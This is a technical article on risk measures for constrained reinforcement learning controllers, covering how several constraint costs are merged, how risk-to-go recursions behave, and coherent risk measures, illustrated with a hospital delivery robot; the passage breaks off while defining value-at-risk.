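# Risk measures and monotonicity guarantees for constrained reinforcement learning controllers

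## Controllers, constraints and risk-to-go

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Constrained reinforcement learning adds limits on harm. For example, a delivery robot must deliver parcels quickly while keeping collisions and overheating within bounds. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy, or controller. A risk measure summarizes the uncertain future harm from a controller as one number, which engineers can limit and use to compare controllers. A monotonicity guarantee is a proof that a certain change, such as greater harm later on or a switch to another controller, can move that number in only one direction.

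Such proofs matter because engineers build controllers out of other controllers. They switch between a fast controller and a cautious one, add a shield that replaces a learned policy's dangerous actions with safer ones, or repeatedly overwrite the policy during training. A combination of safe parts is provably safe in some cases, but in others a three-state counterexample shows that it can be unsafe.

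### The robot as a Markov decision process

Suppose the robot carries parcels along hospital corridors. At each step it is in a state $s$, which records its position, its motor temperature and anything else that matters. It takes an action $a$, such as driving fast or driving slowly, and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The states, the actions, the transition probabilities, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a distribution over starting states together make up a Markov decision process. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action in each state.

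The robot earns a reward when it delivers a parcel. Constraint costs measure harm separately. The collision cost $c_1$ is 1 at any step in which the robot hits something, and the overheating cost $c_2$ is 1 at any step in which the motor is above its rated temperature. Each is 0 otherwise. These definitions don't yet specify how many overheated steps are as bad as one collision.

The usual way to add up rewards or costs over a run is to discount them, multiplying those that occur $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. This keeps the total finite even if the run never ends. Discounting is mostly harmless for rewards but a little odd for safety. With $\gamma = 0.8$, a collision ten steps away counts for $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$ of a collision now, although it would hurt the person in the corridor just as much.

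### Where to put the limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a limit $L_i$ on the expected total of each cost. The task is to find

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le L_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The standard reference on constrained Markov decision processes is Altman's 1999 book. Its publisher, Routledge, describes it as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) points out that this formulation is popular because the constraint has the same mathematical form as the reward, so the same methods can handle both.

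Some harms behave like a budget. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charger before using more energy than its battery holds. Heat in a motor may be similar, but collisions are not. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) object in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the limit in a CMDP is usually above zero, so a controller may collide now and then and still comply.

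The expectation also averages over starting states. Suppose the robot starts 19 runs in 20 at the pharmacy, where it never collides, and one run in 20 at the loading dock, where it collides once per run. The average is 0.05 collisions per run, which is within a limit of 0.1, even though runs from the dock have ten times as many collisions as the limit allows. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) raises this problem.

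One alternative is to set a limit at every step. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require $c_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \le w_i$ for every transition of every run the policy can produce, and treat collision avoidance as the typical case. This is the strictest of the common choices, and it is sometimes impossible to satisfy. For example, if a visitor may step out from behind a door, no policy that moves at all can keep the chance of contact at zero.

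A limit on the probability of ever failing leaves room for bad luck:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{the robot enters an unsafe state at some step}) \le \delta.$$

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note that this form and the expected-total form are not equivalent. Their method covers both, and they used it to train controllers for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone, though some assumptions of their theory do not hold in those experiments.

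A hypothetical example shows that these limits can accept different controllers. Over 1,000 delivery runs, controller A gets stuck against a trolley in 10 runs and hits it ten times in each. Controller B has one collision in each of 100 runs. Both average 0.1 collisions per run, so a CMDP limit on average collisions accepts both or neither. A has at least one collision in 1% of runs and B in 10%, so a 5% limit on the probability of any collision during a run accepts only A. A limit of zero collisions at every step excludes both.

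By Boole's inequality, the expected number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so an expected count of at most 0.05 ensures a failure probability of at most 5%. Wachi and colleagues use this to replace the limit on failure probability with a limit on the expected count. The new limit is stricter, and controller A breaks it despite failing in only 1% of runs. The guarantee also requires undiscounted counts. With $\gamma = 0.8$, a robot that is certain to collide once, ten steps from now, has a discounted count of 0.11 and a failure probability of 1.

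Wachi and colleagues describe a neater conversion for budgets that must hold in every run. If the motor tolerates three hot steps per delivery, the state includes the remaining allowance, and the cost at each step must not exceed it. Because costs are never negative, the robot stays within the total budget exactly when it meets every step limit. A sensible specification for the robot would probably use this conversion for heat and limit the probability of ever having a collision.

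### Risk-to-go and action risk

All of these limits apply to whole runs, but a controller has to act in its current state. A state that is safe now can still lead to a violation later. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) distinguishes states that satisfy every constraint now from those that will keep satisfying them under a given policy. A robot moving at full speed two metres from a wall is in the first group but may not be in the second.

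Risk-to-go puts a number on this difference. Let $h(s,a)$ be the per-step risk, a single number for the danger of one step. With one constraint it can simply be that constraint's cost; how to merge several costs into one is a separate problem. The risk-to-go $J^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted total of $h$ from state $s$ onward if the robot follows $\pi$. The action risk $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same total if the robot takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Each satisfies a Bellman recursion, an equation that ties the value at one step to the values at the next:

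$$J^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[h(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, J^\pi(s')\Big]$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = h(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s',a')$$

A designer does not have to merge the costs first. *Multi-Constraint Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) keeps a separate risk-to-go and a separate action risk for each constraint. It also changes where the limit applies, requiring the action risk to stay below it at every state and action that the policy can reach, however rarely. Averaging would therefore no longer hide the risk at the loading dock.

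The smallest interesting version of the robot has three states, Cool, Hot and Done, and the per-step risk is the overheating cost.

| State and action | Risk now | To Cool | To Hot | To Done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool, drive fast | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cool, drive slowly | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Hot, crawl | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Done ends the run, so its risk-to-go is 0. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and the policy that always drives fast when cool, the recursion in Hot is $J = 1 + 0.8 \times 0.25 \times J$, which gives $J(\text{Hot}) = 1.25$. In Cool the current cost is 0, but the risk-to-go is $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 1.25 = 0.5$.

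The action risk of driving fast in Cool is also 0.5, since that is what the policy does anyway. For one slow step followed by the usual fast driving, the action risk is

$$0.8 \times (0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1.25 + 0.4 \times 0) = 0.3.$$

If the robot drives slowly every time it is cool, the risk-to-go solves $J = 0.8 \times (0.5J + 0.125)$, so $J(\text{Cool}) = 1/6$, or about 0.17. This differs from the action risk of 0.3 because an action risk describes a single departure from a policy, not a permanent change to it.

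### Three meanings of "monotone"

The literature uses one word for three different properties, and confusing them produces false proofs.

A *monotone risk measure* never rates a loss as riskier than another loss that is at least as large in every outcome. Expected value is monotone, and so is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. The gap between the best and worst outcomes is not monotone, because it is 10 for a loss that is equally likely to be 0 or 10, but 0 for a certain loss of 10, which is at least as large in every outcome.

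A *monotone recursion* is a step-by-step risk equation in which raising the risk of later states never lowers the risk of earlier ones. Write $T_\pi$ for the operation that takes any guess $J$ about future risk and returns the right-hand side of the first recursion above. Then monotonicity says that $J \le J'$ in every state implies $T_\pi J \le T_\pi J'$ in every state. For expected cost the reason is plain in the robot's numbers. When it drives fast, the risk in Cool is

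$$(T_\pi J)(\text{Cool}) = 0.4\,J(\text{Hot}) + 0.4\,J(\text{Done}).$$

If the guess for Hot rises from 1.25 to 2, the risk in Cool rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The risk cannot fall, because each weight is a discount factor times a probability, and neither is negative. When the guesses rise from $J$ to $J'$, the risk for each action changes by $\gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,[J'(s') - J(s')]$, and every term in this sum is at least zero.

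The property still holds when the robot picks the least risky action in each state instead of following a fixed policy. *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (2026) gives the short argument: under the lower guess, the minimum over policies is at most what any one policy gives, which is at most what that policy gives under the higher guess. Both versions are well known, and *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (2026) treats them as such. Bertsekas's *Abstract Dynamic Programming* bases its whole theory on the structure of the recursion, with monotonicity as one of the features that decide which results hold. In chapter 4 of the second edition (2019), monotonicity is a standing assumption.

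If we start by guessing zero risk in every state and apply the recursion repeatedly, the value for Cool rises from 0 to 0.4, 0.48, 0.496 and so on toward 0.5. *Affine Monotonic and Risk-Sensitive Models in Dynamic Programming* (2016) proves that values rise this way for any recursion with non-negative costs and weights. An engineer who starts from zero and stops early will therefore never overstate the risk, and will usually understate it. Starting with a guess that is too high in every state is safer, because the estimate never falls below the true value.

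Other recursions share the property. Ganai and colleagues compute the probability of ever failing as 1 in an unsafe state and as the average of the next states' probabilities elsewhere. If Hot counts as unsafe, fast driving gives 0.5 in Cool. Hao and colleagues use a per-step risk $h(s)$ between 0 and 1 and the recursion $F(s) = h(s) + \gamma\,(1-h(s))\,\mathbb{E}[F(s')]$, which gives future risk less weight when the current risk is higher but keeps the weights non-negative. A recursion that scored Cool by the difference between its next states' risks would lack the property, because raising the risk of Done from 0 to 1.25, the same as Hot's, would lower Cool's score from 1.25 to 0.

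A *no-riskier guarantee* is a proof about two controllers, for instance that a new one has at most the risk of the old one. It does not follow from a monotone recursion alone, because monotonicity relates two guesses about the future under the same controller, and each controller has its own recursion. For example, fast and slow driving both have monotone recursions, but changing from slow to fast triples the risk in Cool.

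Some guarantees of this type concern single training updates. Hao and colleagues prove that, when the direction that improves the task conflicts with the direction that reduces risk, their update improves both, provided that the gradients are exact and the step is small enough. The risk here is an average over starting states, so it could fall even as the risk from the loading dock rises. In papers on policy optimisation, "monotonic improvement" often refers to reward rather than risk.

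The toy robot has one constraint, known probabilities and a risk that is just an average. These simplifications avoid three questions. The first is how to define risk when there are several costs and when rare disasters matter more than their effect on the mean. The second is whether a given definition ranks actions and policies consistently, or whether the ranking can depend on the constraint considered or reverse partway through a run. The third is whether a controller that switches between two others keeps its risk within bounds if each of them does.

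## The risk of a single step under several constraints

The recursion for risk-to-go requires one number for the danger of each step, but the delivery robot has two constraint costs, one for collisions and one for overheating, so the designer has to combine them. The method of combining them determines which of two steps counts as more dangerous, and therefore affects the risk-to-go.

So far each cost has been 0 or 1. Suppose instead that each cost measures how far the robot exceeds a limit. A contact cost of 0.3 means a force 30% above the permitted one. A motor cost of 0.3 means a temperature 30% of the way from the rated value to the one that destroys the motor. In one step both costs are 0.3, and in another the contact cost is 0.5 and the motor cost is 0. The last two rows below use the smooth maximum of Hao and colleagues.

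| Rule | Both limits exceeded by 0.3 | One limit exceeded by 0.5 | Riskier step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 0.6 | 0.5 | Double violation |
| Number of limits exceeded | 2 | 1 | Double violation |
| Largest violation | 0.3 | 0.5 | Single violation |
| Smooth maximum, sensitivity 1 | 0.210 | 0.196 | Double violation |
| Smooth maximum, sensitivity 10 | 0.262 | 0.391 | Single violation |

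All five rules give a step a score of zero exactly when the robot stays within every limit. If one step is at least as bad as another on every constraint, none of the rules gives it a lower score. They can rank two steps in opposite orders only when one is worse on one constraint and better on another.

### Adding, counting and taking the worst

In a weighted sum, $h = \sum_i w_i c_i$, each weight converts newtons or degrees into a common unit of risk, at the same rate however severe the violation. With a contact weight of 1 and a motor weight of $w$, the double violation is riskier only if $0.3 + 0.3w > 0.5$, which means $w$ must exceed two thirds.

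*OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands learn to play the piano, merges its safety costs this way. It adds up the costs for excessive joint motion, contact between the hands, actuator power and risks to particular joints, and applies a single limit to the total over an episode. A policy can therefore let the hands touch more often if it saves enough power. That trade-off may be acceptable for wear on a machine, but it is hard to defend when one of the costs is injury to a person.

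A count is a sum of 0-or-1 costs with equal weights. It has no units, but it depends only on whether each threshold is exceeded, so a force 1% over the limit counts the same as one ten times the limit. In *CRAX* (2026), another benchmark, leaving the permitted region or exceeding a speed limit incurs a binary cost, while the cost of rising too high grows with the excess. A designer who added the two kinds of cost together would again need an exchange rate between them.

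If the risk of a step is its largest violation, $h = \max_i c_i$, a low value on one constraint can't offset a high value on another, so a cooler motor can't make up for a hard knock. The $c_i$ still need comparable units, because otherwise the constraint with the largest numbers determines $h$.

*CaT* (2024), a paper on legged robots, handles the units by dividing each violation by a running average of that constraint's largest recent violations, $c_i^{\max}$. Its method, Constraints as Terminations, makes the learning algorithm lose all later reward in a run with probability

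$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i \,\min\!\Big(\frac{c_i}{c_i^{\max}},\,1\Big),$$

where $p_i$ caps the penalty for constraint $i$. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train a simulated spacecraft that captures tumbling debris. They like the maximum because simultaneous violations don't pile up into an overwhelming penalty, and because a designer can add a constraint without retuning the others. The price is that several violations at once cost no more than the worst of them, as *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out.

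Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also found a fault in the normalisation. Each constraint has one scale for the whole task, set by its largest violations. If the spacecraft exceeds a speed limit by 0.5 while approaching and by 0.01 while gripping, the second violation is only about 2% of the scale, although precision matters most while gripping. They split such a constraint into a loose limit that always applies and a tight one that applies during contact, each with its own scale.

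A scale that changes during training can also reverse a ranking. With scales of 0.6 for contact and 0.5 for the motor, and both caps at 1, a contact violation of 0.3 scores 0.5 and a motor violation of 0.2 scores 0.4. If training later reduces the motor's scale to 0.25, the same motor violation scores 0.8, which is higher than the contact violation's 0.5. Anyone who compares policies from different stages of training should therefore freeze the scales first.

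### The smooth maximum

The maximum has a kink wherever two constraints tie for worst, which is awkward for methods that follow gradients. Log-sum-exp smooths the kink:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{\beta c_i}.$$

The largest cost dominates the sum, increasingly so as the sensitivity $\beta$ rises. *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) gives an elementary proof that the log-sum-exp value is never below the largest cost and never more than $\log m/\beta$ above it. The version in *Barrier-State-Based Safe Navigation in Complex Environments Using Look-Ahead Safety Corridors* (2026) subtracts $\log m/\beta$, so its result can fall below the largest cost but never exceed it.

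This shift matters for safety because a limit on the shifted value, unlike one on the unshifted value, does not limit the worst violation. *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (2025) merges safety margins, which are positive when the system is safe, into a smooth minimum that never exceeds the smallest margin. Every constraint therefore holds if the merged margin is non-negative. With only one constraint, its safety filter can also compute a corrected action from a formula, without a numerical optimiser.

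Hao and colleagues use a shifted form with one extra term:

$$H = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{\beta c_i}\Big) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log(m+1).$$

The 1 inside the logarithm acts as an additional constraint whose cost is always zero. At sensitivity 1, $H = \log(1+2e^{0.3}) - \log 3 = 0.210$ for the double violation and $H = \log(2+e^{0.5}) - \log 3 = 0.196$ for the single violation. $H$ can understate the worst violation by up to $\log(m+1)/\beta$. With two constraints and sensitivity 10, this limit is 0.110, and the single violation of 0.5 scores 0.391, which is 0.109 too low.

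As $\beta$ approaches zero, $H$ approaches $\sum_i c_i/(m+1)$ and ranks steps as the sum does. As $\beta$ grows, $H$ ranks them as the maximum does. For the two steps in the table, the order changes at a sensitivity of about 1.64, but nothing about the robot makes that value special. The effect of a given sensitivity also depends on the units, because the sensitivity multiplies the costs. If the designer measures violations in tenths, the costs become (3, 3) and (5, 0). At sensitivity 1 they score 2.62 and 3.91, so changing the units alone reverses the ranking.

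The score also depends on the number of constraints, so adding satisfied constraints makes the same violation look safer. At sensitivity 1, a violation of 0.5 scores 0.281 if it is the only constraint, 0.196 with one satisfied constraint beside it, and 0.057 with nine. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) uses a similar normalised form, log-mean-exp, to merge the safety costs of a flight's steps, and cites reduced dependence on the number of terms as its advantage. This advantage holds when all the terms are similar, since ten equal costs then score the same as one, but not when most of them are zero. Designers should therefore not compare values of $H$ between robots with different lists of constraints.

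### The probability that any constraint fails

The scores above describe violations that have already happened. Before the robot acts, its violations are uncertain, and the designer may care only about the probability that it will violate at least one constraint. This probability needs no units or weights, but a designer who uses it alone treats all violations as equally bad, whether the robot brushes a trolley or knocks someone over.

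Something fails exactly when the largest violation is above zero. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) describes how to replace a joint limit with an equivalent limit on one such quantity. The difficulty is that the probability depends on how the failures overlap, which is often unknown. The union bound, which is Boole's inequality applied to constraints instead of steps, avoids the question. If constraint $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, then

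$$\mathbb{P}(\text{at least one fails}) \le \sum_i p_i.$$

This lets a designer divide a joint limit of 5% into, say, 3% for collisions and 2% for overheating, and check each separately. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) divides its limit this way. Choosing the shares is itself a problem, and according to the 2019 overview, choosing them together with the decision makes the optimisation intractable.

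The bound is safe to use for enforcing a risk limit, but it can rank options incorrectly. Suppose that on one route the robot hits a trolley in 10% of runs, and the motor overheats in exactly those runs because it stalls against the trolley. The true risk is 10%, but the bound is 20%. On another route the robot collides in 15% of runs and never overheats, so the true risk and the bound are both 15%. The bound ranks the second route as safer, although its true risk is 1.5 times that of the first. A 15% risk limit enforced through the bound would therefore reject the safer route and accept the other.

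The sum of the $p_i$ is only an upper bound on the true risk, and the gap between the two differs from action to action. The true risk is also at least the largest single $p_i$. The first route's risk is therefore between 10% and 20%, while the second's is exactly 15%, so these figures don't show which route is riskier. They would if one action's sum were no greater than the other's largest single probability. With $m$ constraints, the bound can be up to $m$ times the true risk.

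Tighter bounds need information about how often constraints fail together. *Efficient Relaxations for Joint Chance Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2016) subtracts the probability that voltage limits fail together from the sum of the individual probabilities or, when that joint probability can't be computed, subtracts the smallest value the individual probabilities allow. For rare failures that value is usually zero, so the bound for the two failures of 10% is still 20%. With a simulator, it is simpler to count the runs in which any constraint fails.

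The bound is loose in the same way when a designer adds failure probabilities over time. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) compares the bound with a direct calculation in a numerical example and finds it conservative even when it is used only to evaluate a fixed policy.

### The Constraint Aggregation Function

Hao and colleagues combine a merging rule and a recursion in their Constraint Aggregation Function (CAF). They start from functions $g_i(s)$ that are positive when the robot exceeds limit $i$ and at most zero otherwise, and keep only the positive part, $c_i(s) = \max(g_i(s), 0)$. A cold motor therefore earns no credit against a collision. The smooth maximum turns these costs into $H(s)$, and an exponential squeezes it into the range from 0 up to, but not including, 1:

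$$h(s) = 1 - e^{-\omega H(s)}, \qquad \omega > 0.$$

Squashing preserves the order of two known violations, but not always the order of two uncertain ones. With $\omega = 1$, a step with $H = 0.5$ for certain has a per-step risk of 0.393. A step with an even chance of $H = 0$ or $H = 1$ has the same mean violation, but its mean per-step risk is only 0.316. A designer who worries most about rare, severe harm would want the second step to have the higher risk.

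The next ingredient is a survival weight, which shrinks after each violation:

$$W_0 = 1, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t\,(1-h(s_t)).$$

The CAF is the expected discounted total of the weighted risks:

$$F^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, W_t\, h(s_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

We can interpret $h(s_t)$ as the probability that the run ends at step $t$ if it reaches that step. Then $W_t$ is the probability that the run reaches step $t$, and $W_t h(s_t)$ is the probability that it ends there. Since $W_t h(s_t) = W_t - W_{t+1}$, the first $T$ of these probabilities sum to $1 - W_T$, which is at most 1. Discounting can only lower the sum, so $F^\pi$ lies between 0 and 1.

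The recursion introduced earlier follows by separating the first term, $h(s)$. Every later term contains the factor $\gamma(1-h(s))$, and what remains is the same sum started from the next state:

$$F^\pi(s) = h(s) + \gamma\,(1-h(s))\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[F^\pi(s')].$$

For example, suppose the robot is within its limits now, exceeds one limit by 0.5 at the next step and both by 0.3 at the one after, and then finishes safely. With $\beta = 10$, $\omega = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, the per-step risks are 0, 0.324 and 0.230. Working backwards gives a CAF of 0.23 at the last violation, $0.324 + 0.8 \times 0.676 \times 0.230 \approx 0.45$ at the first, and $0.8 \times 0.45 = 0.36$ now.

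A robot can't lower its score by doing harm early, even though a violation now makes later ones count for less. If the future stays the same, raising $h(s)$ by a small amount raises $F^\pi(s)$ by at least $1-\gamma$ times that amount, because the expected future value is at most 1.

The recursion has only one solution. If two guesses $F$ and $G$ differ by at most $d$ in every state, then after the right-hand side is applied once to each, they differ by at most $\gamma(1-h(s))\,d \le \gamma d$ in state $s$. Repeating this shrinks the difference toward zero, so every starting guess converges to the same function. With $\gamma = 0.8$, twenty rounds reduce the largest error to at most about 1% of its initial size.

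A drawback of the bounded scale is that repeated harm adds little to $F$ when the survival weight is small. If $h = 0.5$ at every step forever, then $F = 0.5/(1-0.4) = 0.83$, compared with 0.5 for a single violation followed by safety. An ordinary discounted total would be 2.5 for the repeated violations and 0.5 for the single one. Hao and colleagues accept this drawback and describe the learning signal as better suited to avoiding violations than to recovering from them.

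Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) use a closely related method in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, where the weights apply to the task reward. At each step the run continues with probability $e^{-\lambda \sum_i c_i}$. Adding the costs in this way is equivalent to multiplying separate survival probabilities, as if each constraint could end the run independently. They prove that a survival score of this kind doesn't limit the accumulated cost in general. Even in a problem with two states and two actions, the score can stay fixed while the cost grows without bound. They recommend using survival for local operating limits, such as the force on a joint, and an additive total for budgets such as fuel. The same caution applies to the CAF.

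The constant $\omega$ moves the CAF between two older measures. As $\omega$ approaches zero, $F^\pi/\omega$ approaches the expected discounted total of $H$. As $\omega$ grows without limit, $h$ becomes a binary indicator of any violation. If the policy is also deterministic, the CAF becomes the constraint decay function $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists that function with two others, the discounted count of violations and the largest violation over the whole run. Each is at most zero exactly when the policy never violates a constraint. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise finds that the choice among such functions does not affect which states are safe forever. A graded measure like the CAF has the advantage of ranking the remaining states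 and giving a more informative signal during training.

### What needs deterministic dynamics, and what softplus loses

Hao and colleagues assume that each action in a given state leads to only one next state, although the policy may choose its actions at random. The boundedness, the recursion and the unique fixed point do not depend on deterministic transitions, because the proofs use only averages and still work if the recursion also averages over random next states. Milosevic and colleagues prove the corresponding contraction with random transitions.

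For deterministic dynamics and a deterministic policy, Hao and colleagues prove that the CAF $F^\pi(s)$ is zero exactly when the policy never violates a constraint from $s$ onward, and that a robot which starts in such a state remains in such states. They add that the proof of the first claim also covers random policies, with "never" replaced by "with probability zero". The same argument extends to random transitions, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if they are zero with probability 1. But the result helps little in a busy corridor, where every moving robot has a positive CAF and only the ranking of those values is useful.

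When transitions are random, the CAF can no longer be read as a countdown. With a binary indicator and $\gamma = 0.8$, a value near 0.4 in a deterministic world means a violation four steps away, since $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. In a random world, it could also mean an even chance of a violation at the next step. Random transitions also make the action risk, $Q(s,a) = h(s) + \gamma(1-h(s))F^\pi(s')$, harder to estimate, because one observed transition gives its exact value if $s'$ is certain but only a noisy sample otherwise. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) keeps the countdown by using the worst case instead of probabilities, counting the steps to the earliest violation that its uncertain model allows.

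For training, Hao and colleagues replace the positive part with the softplus function, $\frac{1}{\kappa}\log(1+e^{\kappa g_i})$, which has no kink at the limit. Softplus is always positive (on the limit itself it equals $\log 2/\kappa$, or 0.069 for $\kappa = 10$), so a robot that obeys every constraint still has a positive CAF. They acknowledge this and use a small threshold instead of zero.

No threshold fixes the ranking, though. With $\kappa = \beta = 10$, $\omega = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, a robot that stays exactly at both limits forever has a per-step risk of 0.050 and a CAF of 0.21. A robot that exceeds one limit by 0.2 once, and then stays far inside both, has a CAF of 0.12. The robot that never crosses a limit scores worse, and any threshold that accepts it also accepts the robot that does. A larger $\kappa$ reduces the risk assigned to a robot that crosses no limit, but makes the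 bend in the risk function at the limit sharper.

The emergency-braking experiment compares the learned CAF with a known safety boundary. The CAF follows the boundary closely except in regions rarely visited during training. The task has only one constraint, avoiding the obstacle, so it does not test the merging rule.

### Limiting each constraint at every reachable action

The other option is to leave the constraints unmerged. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, name their version of this the uniformly constrained Markov decision process (UCMDP). If $Q_i^\pi(s,a)$ is the action risk for constraint $i$ alone, the policy must satisfy

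$$Q_i^\pi(s,a) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } (s,a) \text{ that } \pi \text{ reaches with positive probability.}$$

The CAF merges the constraints before looking ahead, and its training objective averages over starting states. A UCMDP does neither, so a low motor temperature can't offset a collision. A UCMDP is also less rigid than a ban on risky states. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, two vehicles must get through a narrow corridor. Entering is riskier than waiting, so a ban on risky states would forbid it. A UCMDP permits entry if the policy's expected violations from then on stay within $\epsilon$. Using one limit for all constraints still requires comparable units, which here come from making every cost 0 or 1.

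The algorithm gives up some of this strictness. In theory, a separate penalty multiplier for each constraint, state and action enforces the limits. The algorithm then weights each term by how often the policy visits that state and action. In practice a formula sets the multipliers, and the loading dock again counts roughly in proportion to the number of visits. The weighting would do little harm if the multipliers could grow freely, since a large multiplier can offset infrequent visits.

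The algorithm itself also merges the risks. To decide how far to suppress the task reward, it estimates the chance of avoiding every risk as $e^{-\tau\sum_i Q_i}$, where $\tau$ is a constant. This estimate depends only on the sum of the risks and falls as the sum rises. The penalty term, with equal weights, is instead proportional to $\sum_i Q_i^2$. An action with risks (0.3, 0.3) therefore loses more of its task reward than one with risks (0.5, 0), but has a smaller penalty, because its sum of squares is 0.18 rather than 0.25. The paper motivates the estimate by wrongly claiming that the chance of avoiding every risk is at least the product of the chances of avoiding each one. If two failures each have probability 50% and never occur together, the product is 25% but the true chance of avoiding both is zero.

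In tests, the method reduced collisions by 33% for a simulated four-legged robot among moving obstacles and at least halved violations in a driving simulator. These reductions in overall violations do not establish that the limit held at every reachable action. Even an exact UCMDP would only sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, it accepts an action with risks (0.3, 0.3) and rejects one with risks (0.5, 0). With $\epsilon = 0.2$, it rejects both and gives a robot that must choose one of them no guidance about which is less bad.

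## Measures of uncertain loss and what monotonicity requires of them

An expected value assigns the same risk to a 1% chance of losing 100 as to a certain loss of 1, and the CAF's bounded scale can give the gamble the lower score. A designer who considers the gamble worse needs a different risk measure $\rho$ for the uncertain loss $Z$ of a run. Many exist, but some popular ones can assign a higher risk to a controller that never does more harm than another.

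### The four coherence axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties for measures of financial risk and called a measure that has them all coherent. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credit them with starting the axiomatic theory of such measures. For losses, the properties are:

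| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If $Z \le Z'$ in every outcome, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$ |
| Translation invariance | $\rho(Z+c) = \rho(Z)+c$ for every constant $c$ |
| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(bZ) = b\,\rho(Z)$ for every $b \ge 0$ |
| Subadditivity | $\rho(Z+Z') \le \rho(Z)+\rho(Z')$ |

Monotonicity requires that if controller A loses no more than controller B whatever the visitors in the corridor do, then A's risk is no higher than B's. This condition on the losses is strict, because two controllers tested on different days never face the same disturbances. If the measure depends only on the distribution of losses, as all the measures below do, it is enough that A is no more likely than B to lose more than $z$, for every amount $z$. This weaker condition is enough because we can draw one random percentile and give each controller the loss at that percentile of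 its own distribution. Both distributions stay the same, and A's loss is now at most B's in every outcome.

Translation invariance means that adding a fixed loss, such as 2 for recharging after each run, raises every controller's risk by 2 and doesn't change their ranking. Positive homogeneity means that doubling every loss doubles the risk. Subadditivity lets a designer divide a risk limit between hazards. If the risk from collisions is at most 3 and the risk from overheating is at most 2, the risk of the combined loss is at most 5, however the two losses are related.

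The first two axioms are also what the risk-to-go recursion needs. For a policy that picks one action in each state, replace the expectation with $\rho$:

$$J(s) = h(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma\,\rho\big(J(s')\big).$$

If $\rho$ is monotone, so is this recursion. Suppose two guesses $J$ and $J'$ differ by at most $d$ in every state. Since $J \le J' + d$, monotonicity and translation invariance give $\rho(J) \le \rho(J') + d$, and the same holds with the guesses exchanged. The discount shrinks this difference at each step, so repeated applications of the recursion converge to a single solution, as they do for the CAF. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) proves this convergence for a large family of measures. The recursion applies $\rho$ afresh at every step, which can give a different ranking from applying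 it once to the whole loss.

### Measuring one loss in several ways

Suppose a delivery run costs nothing in repairs with probability 0.90, 1 with probability 0.08 and 10 with probability 0.02. The expected loss is 0.28 and the worst case is 10. Value-at-risk (VaR) at 95% is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds in at most 5% of runs. In general, for a tail fraction $\alpha$,

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : \mathbb{P}(Z > z) \le \alpha\}.$$

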